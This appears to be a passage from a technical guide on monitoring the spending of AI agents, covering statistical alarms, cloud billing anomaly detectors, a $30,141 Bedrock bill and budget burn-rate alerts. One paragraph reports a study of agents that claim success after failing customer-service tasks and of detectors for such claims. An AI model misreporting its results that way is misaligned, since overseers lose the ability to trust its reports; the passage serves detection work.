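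For a run in progress, a TokenCast forecast can replace the historical average. When Ouyang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on search questions, these forecasts were off by 12,900 tokens on average, compared with 23,600 for the median of past runs.

### Standard scores for skewed costs

The usual measure of how unusual a cost is, the standard score, expresses its distance from the average in standard deviations:

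z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the new cost, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. With an average of $10 and a standard deviation of $2, an hour that costs $16 has a score of 3.

The score is unreliable when the spending history contains extreme values, as agents' histories often do. Bai and colleagues describe a "heavy right tail", meaning that a few problems cost far more than the rest. Suppose an agent's last ten runs cost $0.70, $0.80, $0.85, $0.95, $1.00, $1.05, $1.15, $1.30, $1.45 and $30, and the $30 run happened because the agent got stuck. The average is $3.93 and the standard deviation is $9.16, which puts a three-sigma alarm at about $31.40. Another $30 run would not trigger it.

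A robust score avoids this by using medians, which one extreme value can barely move. It also uses the logarithm of each cost, so that a doubling counts the same at any price:

y = ln(cost)

MAD = median of |y − median(y)|

robust score = (y − median(y)) / (1.4826 · MAD).

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Iglewicz and Hoaglin's *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* suggests treating scores above 3.5 as outliers. For the ten runs, the median is about $1.02 and the alarm level is about $3.10. A second stuck run would reach that level after spending a tenth as much as the first.

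The robust score fails if more than half of the past runs were faulty. It also fails if more than half had exactly the same cost, because the MAD is then zero. The monitor has to handle hours with no spending separately, because zero has no logarithm.

The baseline for either score should exclude the value being tested. In a set of ten values, the highest possible standard score is 2.85, so a three-sigma rule that included the new run among the ten could never trigger an alarm.

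### Detecting small increases that last

These scores treat each hour separately, so they are slow to find a small but persistent increase. One alternative is an exponentially weighted average, which combines the newest value with the previous average:

Eₜ = λ · xₜ + (1 − λ) · Eₜ₋₁.

With λ = 0.2, the latest hour has a weight of 20 per cent, the one before it 16 per cent, and so on. Once this average has run for a while, its standard deviation is σ · √(λ / (2 − λ)), or a third of σ, the standard deviation of the hourly figures. If hourly spending averages $10 with a standard deviation of $2, an alarm three standard deviations above the mean can therefore be set at $12 instead of $16. One $16 hour raises the average only to $11.20. Ignoring random variation, a fault that adds $4 an hour raises the average past $12 in the fourth hour.

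A cumulative sum goes further and adds up the excess over time:

S = max(0, S + x − μ − k).

The alarm fires when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k lets small random increases pass, and S never falls below zero, so low-cost hours can't offset a later fault. If μ is $10, k is $0.50 and six hours cost $11, $12, $9, $12, $11 and $13, no single hour is unusual, but S goes from $0.50 to $2.00, $0.50, $2.00, $2.50 and $5.00.

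The difference is large for a fault that adds $1 an hour, or half a standard deviation. A three-sigma alarm at $16 then fires only when spending in an hour is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the new average of $11. The probability of this is 0.0062, so the average wait is 1 / 0.0062, or about 161 hours. Without a fault, the probability is 0.00135 and the average time between false alarms is about 741 hours. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives 370 hours for the version that also fires on unusually low values, because this doubles the probability of a false alarm.

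For the cumulative sum, take k = 0.25σ ($0.50) and h = 8σ ($16). A standard approximation for the average wait is

average wait ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the size of the increase minus k, b is h + 1.166, and all three are in standard deviations. Without a fault, Δ is −0.25 and the formula gives about 738 hours. With the $1 fault, Δ is 0.25 and it gives about 29 hours. Both methods therefore raise a false alarm about once a month, but the cumulative sum finds the fault more than five times as fast. By then the fault has wasted about $29 instead of $161.

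| Extra cost per hour | Average wait, three-sigma rule | Average wait, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 hours | 738 hours |
| $1 | 161 hours | 29 hours |
| $2 | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| $4 | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| $6 | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| $10 | 1 hour | 2 hours |

The three-sigma rule detects large faults faster, so it makes sense to run both and accept about twice as many false alarms. According to the statistical software company SAS, one common way to choose h and k is to make the average wait for an alarm long when nothing is wrong and short when spending rises by an amount that matters. The usual starting point for k is half that increase, which gives the 0.25σ used here.

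These figures assume that each hour's spending is independent of the last and follows a bell curve with a known average and standard deviation. They also assume that the fault starts at full size when the cumulative sum is at zero. Agents' hourly spending is often not independent, because an expensive run that lasts several hours raises spending in each of those hours. The cumulative sum then gives more false alarms than the table suggests. Individual waits also vary widely around the average. With the three-sigma rule, one in ten $1 faults would go undetected for more than 370 hours, or over 15 days.

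### How many alarms are false

One false alarm a month is tolerable for a single agent checked every hour, but the number of false alarms grows with every added agent and check. An operator who checks 200 agents every five minutes makes 57,600 checks a day. At 0.00135 false alarms per check, a three-sigma rule produces about 78 false alarms a day, or one every 18 minutes. To reduce this to one a day, the operator would need to raise the threshold to about 4.1 sigma.

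Alternatively, the alarm could wait for two high readings in a row. This would delay each real alarm by only five minutes and, if the readings were independent, cut false alarms to about one every ten days. But one expensive step can raise two consecutive readings, so the actual reduction in false alarms is smaller.

The rarity of faults causes a second difficulty. Suppose 5 of 10,000 runs are faulty, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of healthy runs. On average it flags 4.5 faulty runs and 100 healthy ones, so only 4.3 per cent of its alarms are right. Statisticians call this share *precision*, and they call the share of faults that the detector catches *recall*. In general,

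precision = r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p)),

where r is the recall, p the share of runs that are faulty and f the share of healthy runs that the detector flags. Even perfect recall would raise precision only to 4.8 per cent. To make half the alarms right, the operator would have to cut f from 1 per cent to about 0.045 per cent.

Such a detector can still be worth having. If each alarm takes $10 of staff time to check, finding one faulty run costs about $232, which is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise waste $600 but not if it would waste only $50. This assumes that people keep checking the alarms, but the FinOps Foundation warns that they may ignore or disable alerts when too many are false.

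The best setting also depends on how often the monitor checks. The 2025 paper *Modeling Anomaly Detection in Cloud Services* simulated a detector that responded to slow performance by adding machines. High precision mattered more when the detector checked often, and high recall mattered more when it checked rarely. The same reasoning applies to spending. A monitor that checks every five minutes can catch a missed fault on the next check, but one that checks once a day may let the fault waste a whole day's money.

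If an alarm also pauses the agent, a false alarm interrupts useful work. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a study of cost accounting for multi-agent systems, measured false pauses at different thresholds alongside the cost of the most expensive transactions. It treats the threshold as a policy choice between protection from extreme costs and the burden of approving paused work.

### AWS's rules for agents

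AWS publishes detection rules specifically for agents in its Agentic AI Lens, a collection of design advice. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* tells customers to collect two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds. They should then send a warning at 2σ and a critical alert at 3σ for figures such as tokens per session and cost per completed task. AWS adds four thresholds for particular faults:

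| Fault | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Reasoning loop | 5 times the average tokens per session |
| Burst of tool calls | 3 times the baseline rate |
| Growth in stored memory | Doubling within an hour |
| Rising cost of work shared among agents | 2 times the historical average |

AWS calls these "reasonable initial thresholds". It claims that detection takes minutes instead of days, but its guidance includes no measurements of how many faults the thresholds catch or how many false alarms they cause. AWS's advice about the baseline also doesn't account for monthly cycles, since four weeks is shorter than almost every month.

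The calculation below is a rough test based on the earlier measurements of healthy spending. For repeated runs of one task, it uses the typical spread of 1.34 that Smékal measured. For mixed work, it uses the developer sessions recorded by Zhu and colleagues, which had a median cost of $0.61 and an average of $9.70. It assumes in both cases that the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve. For the sessions, this assumption predicts that the most expensive 1 per cent cost at least $145. The actual figure was $178, so the fit is only approximate.

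| Rule | Alarm level for one task | Healthy runs above it | Alarm level for mixed sessions | Sessions above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ above average | 1.6 × average | 4% | 33 × average | 0.4% |
| 3σ above average | 1.9 × average | 1% | 49 × average | 0.2% |
| 5 times average | 5 × average | Almost none | 5 × average | 3% |

A 3σ alert would flag 0.135 per cent of healthy runs if spending were normally distributed, but it flags about seven times that share on repeated runs of one task. The fivefold rule almost never gives a false alarm on those repeated runs, but it doesn't flag a stuck run until the run has spent five times the usual amount.

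For mixed sessions, the fivefold rule instead has the lower threshold. A few huge sessions inflate the standard deviation so much that a critical alert fires only at about $470. The fivefold rule fires at $48.50, 80 times the cost of a median session, but would still flag about 130 of the 4,300 sessions. AWS applies this rule to tokens, which may be less skewed than dollars, but a single multiple is unlikely to suit both kinds of work. An operator with thousands of past runs could instead set the alarm at the cost that only one run in 1,000 exceeded, which requires no assumption about how costs are distributed.

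The memory rule has a different weakness, which is that it ignores size. An agent that has just started may reach the threshold by doubling its stored memory from one megabyte to two, which costs almost nothing. A store of ten terabytes could grow by half every hour without reaching it.

### Published tests of detectors

*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant published test, which looked for loops in the records of an agent's steps. The researchers built an assistant that answered questions about the stock market and gave it 525 questions under three versions of its instructions, for a total of 1,575 runs. In 57 of these, the agent repeated itself until it hit a limit or kept producing information it already had. The researchers compared four ways of finding those runs.

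| What the detector looked for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent calls from one component to another | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Unusually frequent sequences of steps | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Very similar outputs from neighbouring steps | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Repeated sequences, then similar outputs | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The call-count detector, the closest to AWS's rule for tool calls, flagged any count more than 1.4 standard deviations above the average. It raised 525 false alarms, because healthy agents also call the same tools often, and missed 32 of the 57 faulty runs. The output detector failed because it treated the share prices of two companies as nearly identical, although the figures differed substantially. Combining the tests worked best, since the combined detector flagged a run only if it repeated both its steps and its results.

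Even the combined method would produce mostly false alarms if faults were rarer. It flagged about 30 of the 1,518 healthy runs, or 2 per cent. At that rate, if only 5 of 10,000 runs were faulty, about 2 per cent of its alarms would be right, compared with 62 per cent in the study. George and colleagues also report each method's results at the threshold that worked best on the test data, which tends to overstate performance. They counted runs whose only problem was redundant steps as healthy, although those steps cost money too.

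*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested detectors on a related problem, agents that claim success after failing a customer-service task. A small statistical model that flagged 10 per cent of the runs caught 72 per cent of the false claims, though half its flags were wrong. The best language-model judge caught only 13 per cent when it flagged the same share of runs, and it took about four seconds per run, compared with about a thousandth of a second for the statistical model. The test did not involve spending, but it suggests that operators needn't pay for a language model to read every run.

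Research on cloud costs rarely uses real bills with known faults. *Hybrid Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Cloud Cost Optimization* (Kata, 2025), a master's project, tested a detector on records of processor, memory and network use, not charges. The detector caught 74.45 per cent of anomalies and correctly passed 78.05 per cent of normal records. Its overall accuracy of 76.25 per cent is halfway between them, which implies that half the test records were anomalies. If only 5 in 10,000 were, the detector would raise almost 600 false alarms for each anomaly it caught.

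Other researchers study denial-of-wallet attacks, in which someone floods a service with requests to inflate its owner's bill. *DoWNet* (2024) turns patterns of requests into images and classifies them with 97.98 per cent accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare faults, because if 5 runs in 10,000 are faulty, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.95 per cent accurate. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) lists the lack of real-world data as a continuing problem. An older study, *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates* (Solanas, Hernandez-Castro and Dutta, 2014), did use the measurements behind a cloud bill to look for misuse such as Bitcoin mining, without inspecting what customers were running.

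When known faults are scarce, researchers can add artificial ones. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) did this with data from working cloud systems, because labelling the real anomalies was impractical. *The Two-Ledger Model* tested a method that compares metered use with the bill, using one synthetic month to which the researchers had added unmetered spending. When that spending was 3.40 per cent of the bill, the method recovered 3.28 per cent, and its largest error was 0.23 percentage points. A real month would be harder because some records would be late or missing.

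Operators can use the same technique on their own agents by taking a month of past spending, adding $1 an hour from a random starting point, and recording how long each detector takes to fire. Repeating this a few hundred times gives an estimate of the wait that doesn't assume a bell curve. Running each detector on the unaltered month shows how many false alarms it raises, provided nothing was wrong that month. None of the studies above measures how well any detector finds faults in the bills of working agents, so an operator's own test may be the best evidence available.

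### Agents without a history

A new agent has no baseline, so its first charges look like a jump from zero and can trigger an alert. The FinOps Foundation advises teams to expect such alerts when they launch a service and to document them. But an operator who gets used to dismissing alerts from new agents could also dismiss one caused by a real fault in an agent's first week.

With only a few runs, the alarm level has to allow for uncertainty in the average and the standard deviation themselves. If ȳ is the average of the logarithms of n past costs and s is their standard deviation, the level is

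exp(ȳ + t · s · √(1 + 1/n)).

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution, which is wider than a bell curve when there are few data points. The table keeps the chance of a false alarm at 0.135 per cent per run and assumes a spread of 1.34.

| Past runs | t | Alarm level, as a multiple of the typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.62 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 4.09 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 3.28 | 2.7 |
| Very many | 3.00 | 2.4 |

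Increasing the number of trial runs from five to ten cuts the alarm level by more than half, but going from 30 to thousands lowers it only slightly. For an agent whose typical run costs 50 cents, the five extra runs cost about $2.50. Until these runs are complete, the operator can use a similar agent's baseline or a fixed dollar limit, as long as someone replaces it later.

Some faults are visible in the code before the agent has spent anything. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for loops that can repeat paid actions without an effective limit. One project, Bisheng, kept calling a model for as long as the model requested another web search. Each search added to the history, and the program didn't limit the number of searches or the time they took. The loop would normally end, but only because the model stopped requesting searches.

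The tool scanned 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 such loops. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of them by hand, a precision of 91.9 per cent, and the tool missed at least seven others. A confirmed loop could run without limit, but may not have done so. The tool also can't find an agent that makes no progress for reasons outside its code, such as a model that keeps rewriting the same file within its permitted number of rounds.

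### Baselines that absorb a slow rise

A baseline has to adapt when spending changes for good reasons, such as a new model or more customers. But if it updates automatically, the cost of a slowly worsening fault can become part of it. Suppose an agent's daily cost grows by 1 per cent a day because it never deletes old notes from its memory. After 90 days, it costs 2.4 times as much as it did at the start. An alarm set at twice the average of the previous 30 days would not go off, because each day's cost is only about 16 per cent above that average. Costs would have to grow by more than 5 per cent a day to set it off.

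More sophisticated detectors can have the same weakness. *Anomaly Detection in a Large-scale Cloud Platform* (2020) tested a model on 145 days of readings from one of IBM's cloud machines. The model found every labelled anomaly, with a precision of 0.74, and the paper lists its ability to "adjust to the new normal trend" as a strength. This prevents endless alarms after a harmless change in server readings, but a new trend in spending may be the fault that the detector should catch. AWS recommends CloudWatch Anomaly Detection, whose limits also adapt to trends, and suggests a second detector on the bill to catch gradual increases. That detector also allows for "natural growth", so it may treat some of these increases as normal.

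A fixed reference solves much of this problem. The operator can save a baseline from a reviewed month, compare current spending with both that baseline and the recent average, and replace the baseline only after a person approves the change. A cumulative sum against that baseline would keep adding up the excess. Cost per task is the better figure to use, since it stays level when the number of customers grows.

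A baseline can also be wrong from the start. If the agent's search tool was already failing during the two to four weeks of data collection, the monitor will treat the extra searches as normal, and the drop in spending after the tool is repaired will look unusual. The FinOps Foundation suggests that most organisations begin by investigating only increases, to limit false alarms, and that experienced ones investigate drops too. Before relying on a baseline, an operator should read the logs of a few typical runs and of the most expensive ones.

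### Finding the cause of an alarm

To trace an increase in the cost of model calls, the operator can divide the cost into factors:

cost = tasks × calls per task × tokens per call × price per token.

Suppose the support agent's daily bill triples from $36 to $108.

| Factor | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 600 | 720 | 1.20 |
| Calls per ticket | 5 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Tokens per call | 8,000 | 10,000 | 1.25 |
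| Price per million tokens | $1.50 | $1.50 | 1.00 |
| Daily cost | $36 | $108 | 3.00 |

The ratios multiply to give the total, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the increase is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of 3. Extra calls account for 63 per cent, longer prompts for 20 per cent and higher demand for 17 per cent. The operator should therefore look first for repeated calls. If the price per token had risen instead, the likely causes would be a more expensive model or a loss of caching.

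AWS recommends a similar breakdown into planning tokens, tool calls and memory growth, with written instructions for investigating each. It also suggests using the agent's identity to decide who receives the alarm. An increase limited to one agent goes to the team that built that agent, while an increase across the whole service goes to the team that runs the machines.

Alarms from the same fault should stay in one record. In an example from the FinOps Foundation, a fault adds $500 a day to the cost of a service. A reviewer who sees a separate alarm each day may dismiss each one as too small to matter, even though the fault costs $15,000 over 30 days.

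## Anomaly detectors that run on the cloud bill

The large cloud providers offer anomaly detectors that run on a customer's billing data. They need little setup and can pick up spending by any program that uses the account, including one running on a stolen key. But most of them work only after the bill has been processed, and they do not cover every kind of charge.

### AWS Cost Anomaly Detection

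AWS's detector uses machine learning to estimate normal spending. It takes its data from Cost Explorer and examines costs after discounts. AWS says the detector runs about three times a day but can take up to 24 hours to detect an anomaly, because the data can be that old.

Customers create monitors to choose which costs the detector examines. A monitor can follow services, accounts, tags or cost categories, which are groups of charges the customer defines. AWS (2025) gives the example of a company with 500 teams, each with its own tag. Such a company used to need 500 monitors, but a single managed monitor can now follow every team. A company's main account can have one managed monitor for services and one for accounts, tags or cost categories.

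It makes sense to monitor both an account's total spending and its spending on each service, because each kind of monitor misses some anomalies. If storage costs rise while machine costs fall by the same amount, the total doesn't change, so a monitor on the total finds nothing, but a service monitor detects the rise in storage. But a service monitor needs ten days of spending on a new service before it can detect anomalies there. If an agent rents machines in an account that has never had any, only a monitor on the total could flag the spending during those ten days.

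Customers also set a threshold for alerts. AWS still detects anomalies below it and shows them in its console, but doesn't send anyone a message. Since March 2023, new Cost Explorer customers have had a service monitor by default, which sends an alert only if an anomaly costs at least $100 and exceeds the expected spending by more than 40 per cent. If a service normally costs $20 a day, the extra spending has to reach $100 to trigger an alert, and if it normally costs $1,000 a day, the extra spending has to exceed $400.

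By default, alerts arrive in a daily email, which can add up to a day to the delay. To get immediate alerts, the customer has to set up a separate message channel.

With each anomaly, AWS lists up to ten likely causes, ranked by cost and broken down by service, account, Region and usage type. The list can omit some causes. If twenty increases of $50 make up a $1,000 anomaly, the ten listed explain only half of it. Techzine's *AWS launches FinOps Agent for cost management* describes a newer tool that matches an anomaly with entries in the audit log to identify who made the change. This shortens the investigation, but the tool starts only after the detector sends an alert.

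Errors in the billing data can also mislead the detector. In July 2026, a pricing error put false estimates into Cost Explorer. According to iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* (2026), some customers who normally paid tens of dollars a month saw estimated bills of billions of dollars. AWS paused its cost estimates while it worked on the problem, so a real fault during the pause could have gone undetected. An operator can check an implausible alert against token counts and the list of running machines before shutting anything down.

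### The $30,141 Bedrock bill

In April 2026, an AWS customer tried out Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. Finout's *What the Latest AI Cost Disasters Are Teaching FinOps Teams* (2026) reports that the customer had already set up a service monitor in the anomaly detector, with alert thresholds of $100 and 40 per cent. The detector never sent an alert, although the invoice after thirty days included $30,141.33 for Bedrock and $675.07 for supporting AWS services. The customer had also used up $8,026.54 in promotional credits.

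AWS bills Claude on Bedrock through AWS Marketplace, its shop for other companies' products, and the detector did not cover Marketplace purchases. Although the customer's settings were sensible, the detector could have examined only the $675, about 2 per cent of the invoice. AWS stated this exclusion in its user guide, naming Claude as an example, and told customers to use AWS Budgets for these charges.

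Finout, which sells a competing product, retells the case second-hand. It attributes the spending to "a few experiments" and does not mention an agent, so the case is evidence of a gap in the detector's coverage, not of a runaway agent.

The credits made the spending harder to notice. The credits and the invoice total $38,842.94, or about $1,295 a day if the customer spent evenly. At that rate, the credits would have covered the first six days, and Finout says there was no notification when they ran out. It recommends separate alerts when 50 and 20 per cent of the credits remain. A $1,000 budget alert would have reached its limit long before the invoice arrived, on the first day if it counted spending covered by credits or on about the seventh if it did not.

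AWS (2026) announced on 19 August that the detector now covers third-party models on Bedrock, including Claude. Customers with a managed service monitor get this coverage automatically, except in AWS's GovCloud and China Regions. Barking Iguana's *Flash Card*, a set of study notes for an AWS exam, points out that other Marketplace purchases are still excluded and need a budget.

Even with this change, the April customer might not have received a useful alert. If the account had never used Bedrock before, the detector would have needed ten days of data, and the customer would have spent about $13,000 by then. Steady spending after that might have looked normal. AWS's announcement does not specify whether a newly adopted model needs its own ten days of history when the account already uses others.

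The gap also affected advice about stolen keys. In July, InfoQ suggested a Bedrock-specific anomaly monitor as a faster way to detect thefts like the one that cost a small agency $14,000 in a day. The attackers in that case used Claude, which the detector did not yet cover.

### Google's early anomalies

Google's standard detector compares each project's costs with its past spending and reports anomalies the next day. It calculates costs before subtracting promotional credits, so a customer using them can still see a sudden rise. Customers can set their own thresholds and mark an increase as expected, which helps the detector adapt.

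In July 2026, Google added a faster version for AI services, called early anomalies, which is still in preview. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) explains that the detector estimates each service's normal daily cost from the project's history, allowing for seasonal patterns. It then compares this baseline with early cost estimates, so it doesn't wait for the processed bill. Each alert lists the three billing items that contributed most to the rise, such as a particular model's output tokens.

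According to Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies*, these alerts should arrive 20 to 40 minutes after the usage. A small fault may take longer to detect, because it has to add enough to the day's cost to look unusual. Google doesn't publish the threshold or let customers change it.

Some thefts are too fast even for early alerts. Finout mentions the head of a small company whose Google bill rose from zero to $10,000 in 30 minutes after someone misused his key. At that rate, the loss would have been between $6,700 and $13,300 by the time an early alert arrived.

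The faster detector covers only a few services. Google's documentation names the Gemini API and Vertex AI, its platform for building with AI models. Nambi's list also includes Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs. Neither list includes ordinary rented machines, so if an agent rented too many of them, the extra spending would appear only in the next day's anomalies.

### Azure's daily check

The China edition of Microsoft Azure's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* describes a slower detector. Once a day, the detector compares a subscription's total usage with a forecast (a subscription is a billing unit similar to an AWS account). The forecast comes from WaveNet, a deep-learning model that is trained on the previous 60 days and can account for patterns such as a rise every Monday.

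The check runs 36 hours after the day ends, so that the data are complete. A fault therefore goes unexamined for 36 hours if it starts just before midnight UTC, and for 60 hours if it starts just after.

Detection can take another day if the fault starts partway through a day. In Microsoft's example, someone replaces a network gateway with a more expensive model. The daily cost of the gateway's resource group rises from about $4.56 to $20.68 on the day of the change and to $30.22 the day after, the first full day at the new price. The first day's increase might be too small to stand out in the subscription's total.

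Azure emails one alert for each anomaly, listing the resource groups whose costs changed most. An operator who overlooks the email gets no reminder.

| Detector | What it examines | Delay | Who sets the alert threshold | Causes listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Cost by service, account, tag or category | Up to 24 hours | Customer | Up to ten |
| Google, standard | Cost by project | Next day | Customer, with automatic defaults | Top services, regions and billing items |
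| Google, early | Estimated daily cost by AI service | 20 to 40 minutes | Google | Top three billing items |
| Azure | Total daily usage of a subscription | 36 to 60 hours | Microsoft | Groups of resources with the largest changes |

### Which faults last long enough

The next table applies three of these delays to faults from earlier sections. It assumes that each fault happened on the provider with that delay, that the first faulty charge set off the alert and that someone stopped the spending as soon as the alert arrived, so real losses would usually be higher.

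| Fault | Full cost | Google, early (40 minutes) | AWS (24 hours) | Azure (60 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key used for one day | $14,000 | $389 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| DN42 agent, 24 hours | $6,531 | Not covered | $6,531 | $6,531 |
| $55.04-an-hour machine left on for a weekend | $3,467 | Not covered | $1,321 | $3,302 |
| $2-an-hour machine forgotten for 30 days | $1,440 | Not covered | $48 | $120 |

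A burst that lasts a day or less can finish before AWS or Azure detects it. In such cases, the alert is useful mainly for finding a key that needs replacing or machines that are still running. The detectors are much better suited to forgotten resources and other faults that last for days or weeks. Amazon's failed $1.8 million job went unnoticed for five months, so a delay of a day or two in the alert would hardly have mattered.

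Whether a lasting fault sets off an alert depends on what other spending the monitor covers. In the earlier example, the forgotten $2-an-hour machine raised a company's machine costs by less than 3 per cent, far below AWS's default threshold of 40 per cent. If the agent had its own account that normally spent $10 a day, the machine's $48 a day would raise spending to almost six times the normal level. The extra spending would reach the $100 minimum in just over two days, as long as AWS treated those days as a single anomaly.

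A very gradual rise is harder to detect, even in a small account, so an operator still needs the fixed baseline described in the previous section.

AWS also plans to make some spending visible sooner. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports that Bedrock Gateway, announced in December 2026, will let companies track model costs within minutes, by model and by user or application. It handles only calls to models, so it will not show the cost of rented machines.

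### Testing coverage with a small expense

An operator can test whether a detector covers an agent's charges by deliberately spending a small amount. Finout recommends first listing every route by which AI charges reach the company, such as Bedrock, a direct contract with a model provider or software with built-in AI features. Each route needs its own test, because a detector that catches charges for a rented machine may still miss charges for Claude.

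Suppose an agent has its own AWS account and normally spends about $10 a day on Opus 5.5 through Bedrock. The operator temporarily lowers the alert threshold from $100 to $10. A test program then uses the agent's usual credentials to make 150 calls, each with 50,000 tokens of new, uncached input and a very short answer. At the first section's rate of $4 per million input tokens, the 7.5 million tokens cost $30, which roughly quadruples the day's spending.

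The operator notes when the calls took place, then checks Cost Explorer, the list of anomalies and the alert channel over the next two days.

| Charge in Cost Explorer | Anomaly in the console | Alert received | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The data are late, or the charge went to another account or provider |
| Yes | No | No | The monitor excludes the charge, has too little history or treats it as normal variation |
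| Yes | Yes | No | The threshold is too high, or the alert is not reaching anyone |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | This route works, and the operator now knows the delay |

The second result is ambiguous. To narrow it down, the operator can spend the same amount on a service with a similar daily cost that the detector is known to cover. If that produces an anomaly, the $30 was probably large enough and the monitor may exclude the model charges. If it doesn't, the operator needs to repeat the test with a larger amount.

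A new service can't pass the test until it has ten days of history, and a new monitor can take 24 hours to start working. Until then, the operator needs a budget alert. On Azure, the test result may take two and a half days or more to arrive. With Google's early anomalies, an alert within an hour shows that the service is covered, but the lack of one proves little because the operator can't lower the threshold.

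After the test, the operator should restore the normal threshold and record the expense so nobody mistakes it for a fault. The operator should also repeat the test whenever the agent moves to a new model, account or provider, since an existing monitor can stop working without warning. AWS's monitor stops if a company's main account becomes a member of another company's group, and Azure stops sending emails if the person who created the alert loses access to the subscription.

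## Alarms at several thresholds

An anomaly detector needs past data, but an operator can set a threshold alarm on an agent's first day. The simplest version is one alert when spending reaches the monthly budget. Anything the agent spends after that, before someone stops it, is over budget. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Storment, the head of the FinOps Foundation, said some organisations learn from an invoice that they have spent their whole year's budget, though he doesn't say how many.

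A single low alarm goes off even when spending is normal. Suppose an agent has a monthly budget of $3,000 and usually spends $85 a day. An alarm at 10 per cent of the budget fires on the fourth day of every normal month. Someone who has dismissed it five times will probably dismiss it the sixth time too, even if it fires on the first day because the agent has spent more than three times its usual amount.

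### Total, forecast and burn rate

Operators can set thresholds on three quantities. In the table, B is the budget, T the length of the budget period, t the time elapsed, S the amount spent so far and r the recent spending rate. W is the amount spent in the last w hours. The operator chooses p, a share of the budget such as 50, 80 or 100 per cent, and m, a multiple of the budgeted rate.

| Threshold | Fires when | Fault it tends to catch first |
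|---|---|---|
| Total spent | S ≥ p · B | Steady overspending by an agent with no history |
| Forecast total | S + r · (T − t) > B | A moderate rise that lasts |
| Burn rate | (W / w) / (B / T) > m | A sudden jump |

An alarm on total spending needs no past usage data. If a new agent spends $200 a day from the start, it passes 50 per cent of the budget during the eighth day. A burn-rate alarm at a multiple of 3 would not go off, because the agent is spending at only twice the budgeted rate. A provider's forecast might not be available yet, since AWS, for example, needs about five weeks of usage data to make one.

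The monthly total is less useful later in the month. AWS sends an alert on actual spending only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold. The $85-a-day agent passes the 50 per cent threshold on day 18 of a normal month, so a fault that starts on day 20 will not trigger that alert. Promotional credits can also hide spending. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* explains that budgets subtract discounts and credits by default, so an agent that runs entirely on credits may appear to spend nothing unless the customer changes this setting.

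The forecast condition can be rearranged as

r > (B − S) / (T − t).

A forecast alarm compares the current rate of spending with the rate that the remaining budget allows. Suppose an agent has a budget of $3,000 for a 30-day month, and a fault raises its spending from $85 to $130 a day on day 11. By the end of that day it has spent $980, and the remaining $2,020 allows about $106 a day. A forecast alarm based on the latest day's spending fires at once, while an alarm set at 80 per cent of the budget fires on day 22.

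A forecast alarm can also fire when current spending is normal. If the agent wastes $900 on day 10 and then goes back to $85 a day, its burn rate soon returns to normal, but the money will run out on day 25. But a forecast also extends any brief peak to the end of the month, so one $30 hour on the first day gives a projected total of about $21,600. Averaging the rate over a day or more makes the forecast steadier but slower to react.

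### Burn-rate alarms over two windows

Burn-rate alarms come from reliability engineering. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of the company's site reliability handbook, applies them to online services with a target such as 99.9 per cent of requests succeeding over 30 days. The 0.1 per cent of requests allowed to fail is the error budget. At a burn rate of 1, the service uses up this budget in exactly 30 days, and at a burn rate of 10, it does so in three days.

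To choose a multiple, the operator decides what share of the budget is worth an alarm and how quickly the service would have to use it. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* gives a formula equivalent to

multiple = share of budget × length of budget period / length of window.

If an agent spends 2 per cent of a 30-day budget in one hour, the multiple is 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4. The table lists Google's recommended starting values and converts them to dollars for a $3,000 budget. A page interrupts the person on call, while a ticket can wait until the next working day.

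| Long window | Short window | Multiple | Share of budget | Spent in long window | Spent in short window | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | $60 | $5 | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | $150 | $12.50 | Page |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | $300 | $25 | Ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | $300 | $25 | Ticket |

Several multiples are necessary because any single one leaves a gap. In Google's example, a service has only a one-hour alarm, set at 36 times the planned rate. The service could use its allowance at 35 times the planned rate and exhaust it in under 21 hours without an alert. With the $3,000 budget, an agent at that rate would be spending about $146 an hour.

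Each alarm fires only if spending exceeds the multiple in both windows. The long window shows that the amount is large enough to matter, and the short one shows that the spending is still going on. Suppose an agent spends $250 an hour for 30 minutes before the operator stops it. The total for the past hour stays above $60 for another 46 minutes. An alarm based only on that total would stay on, and the operator could mistake a second fault for the first. With both windows, the alarm clears in less than four minutes, when the total for the past five minutes falls below $5.

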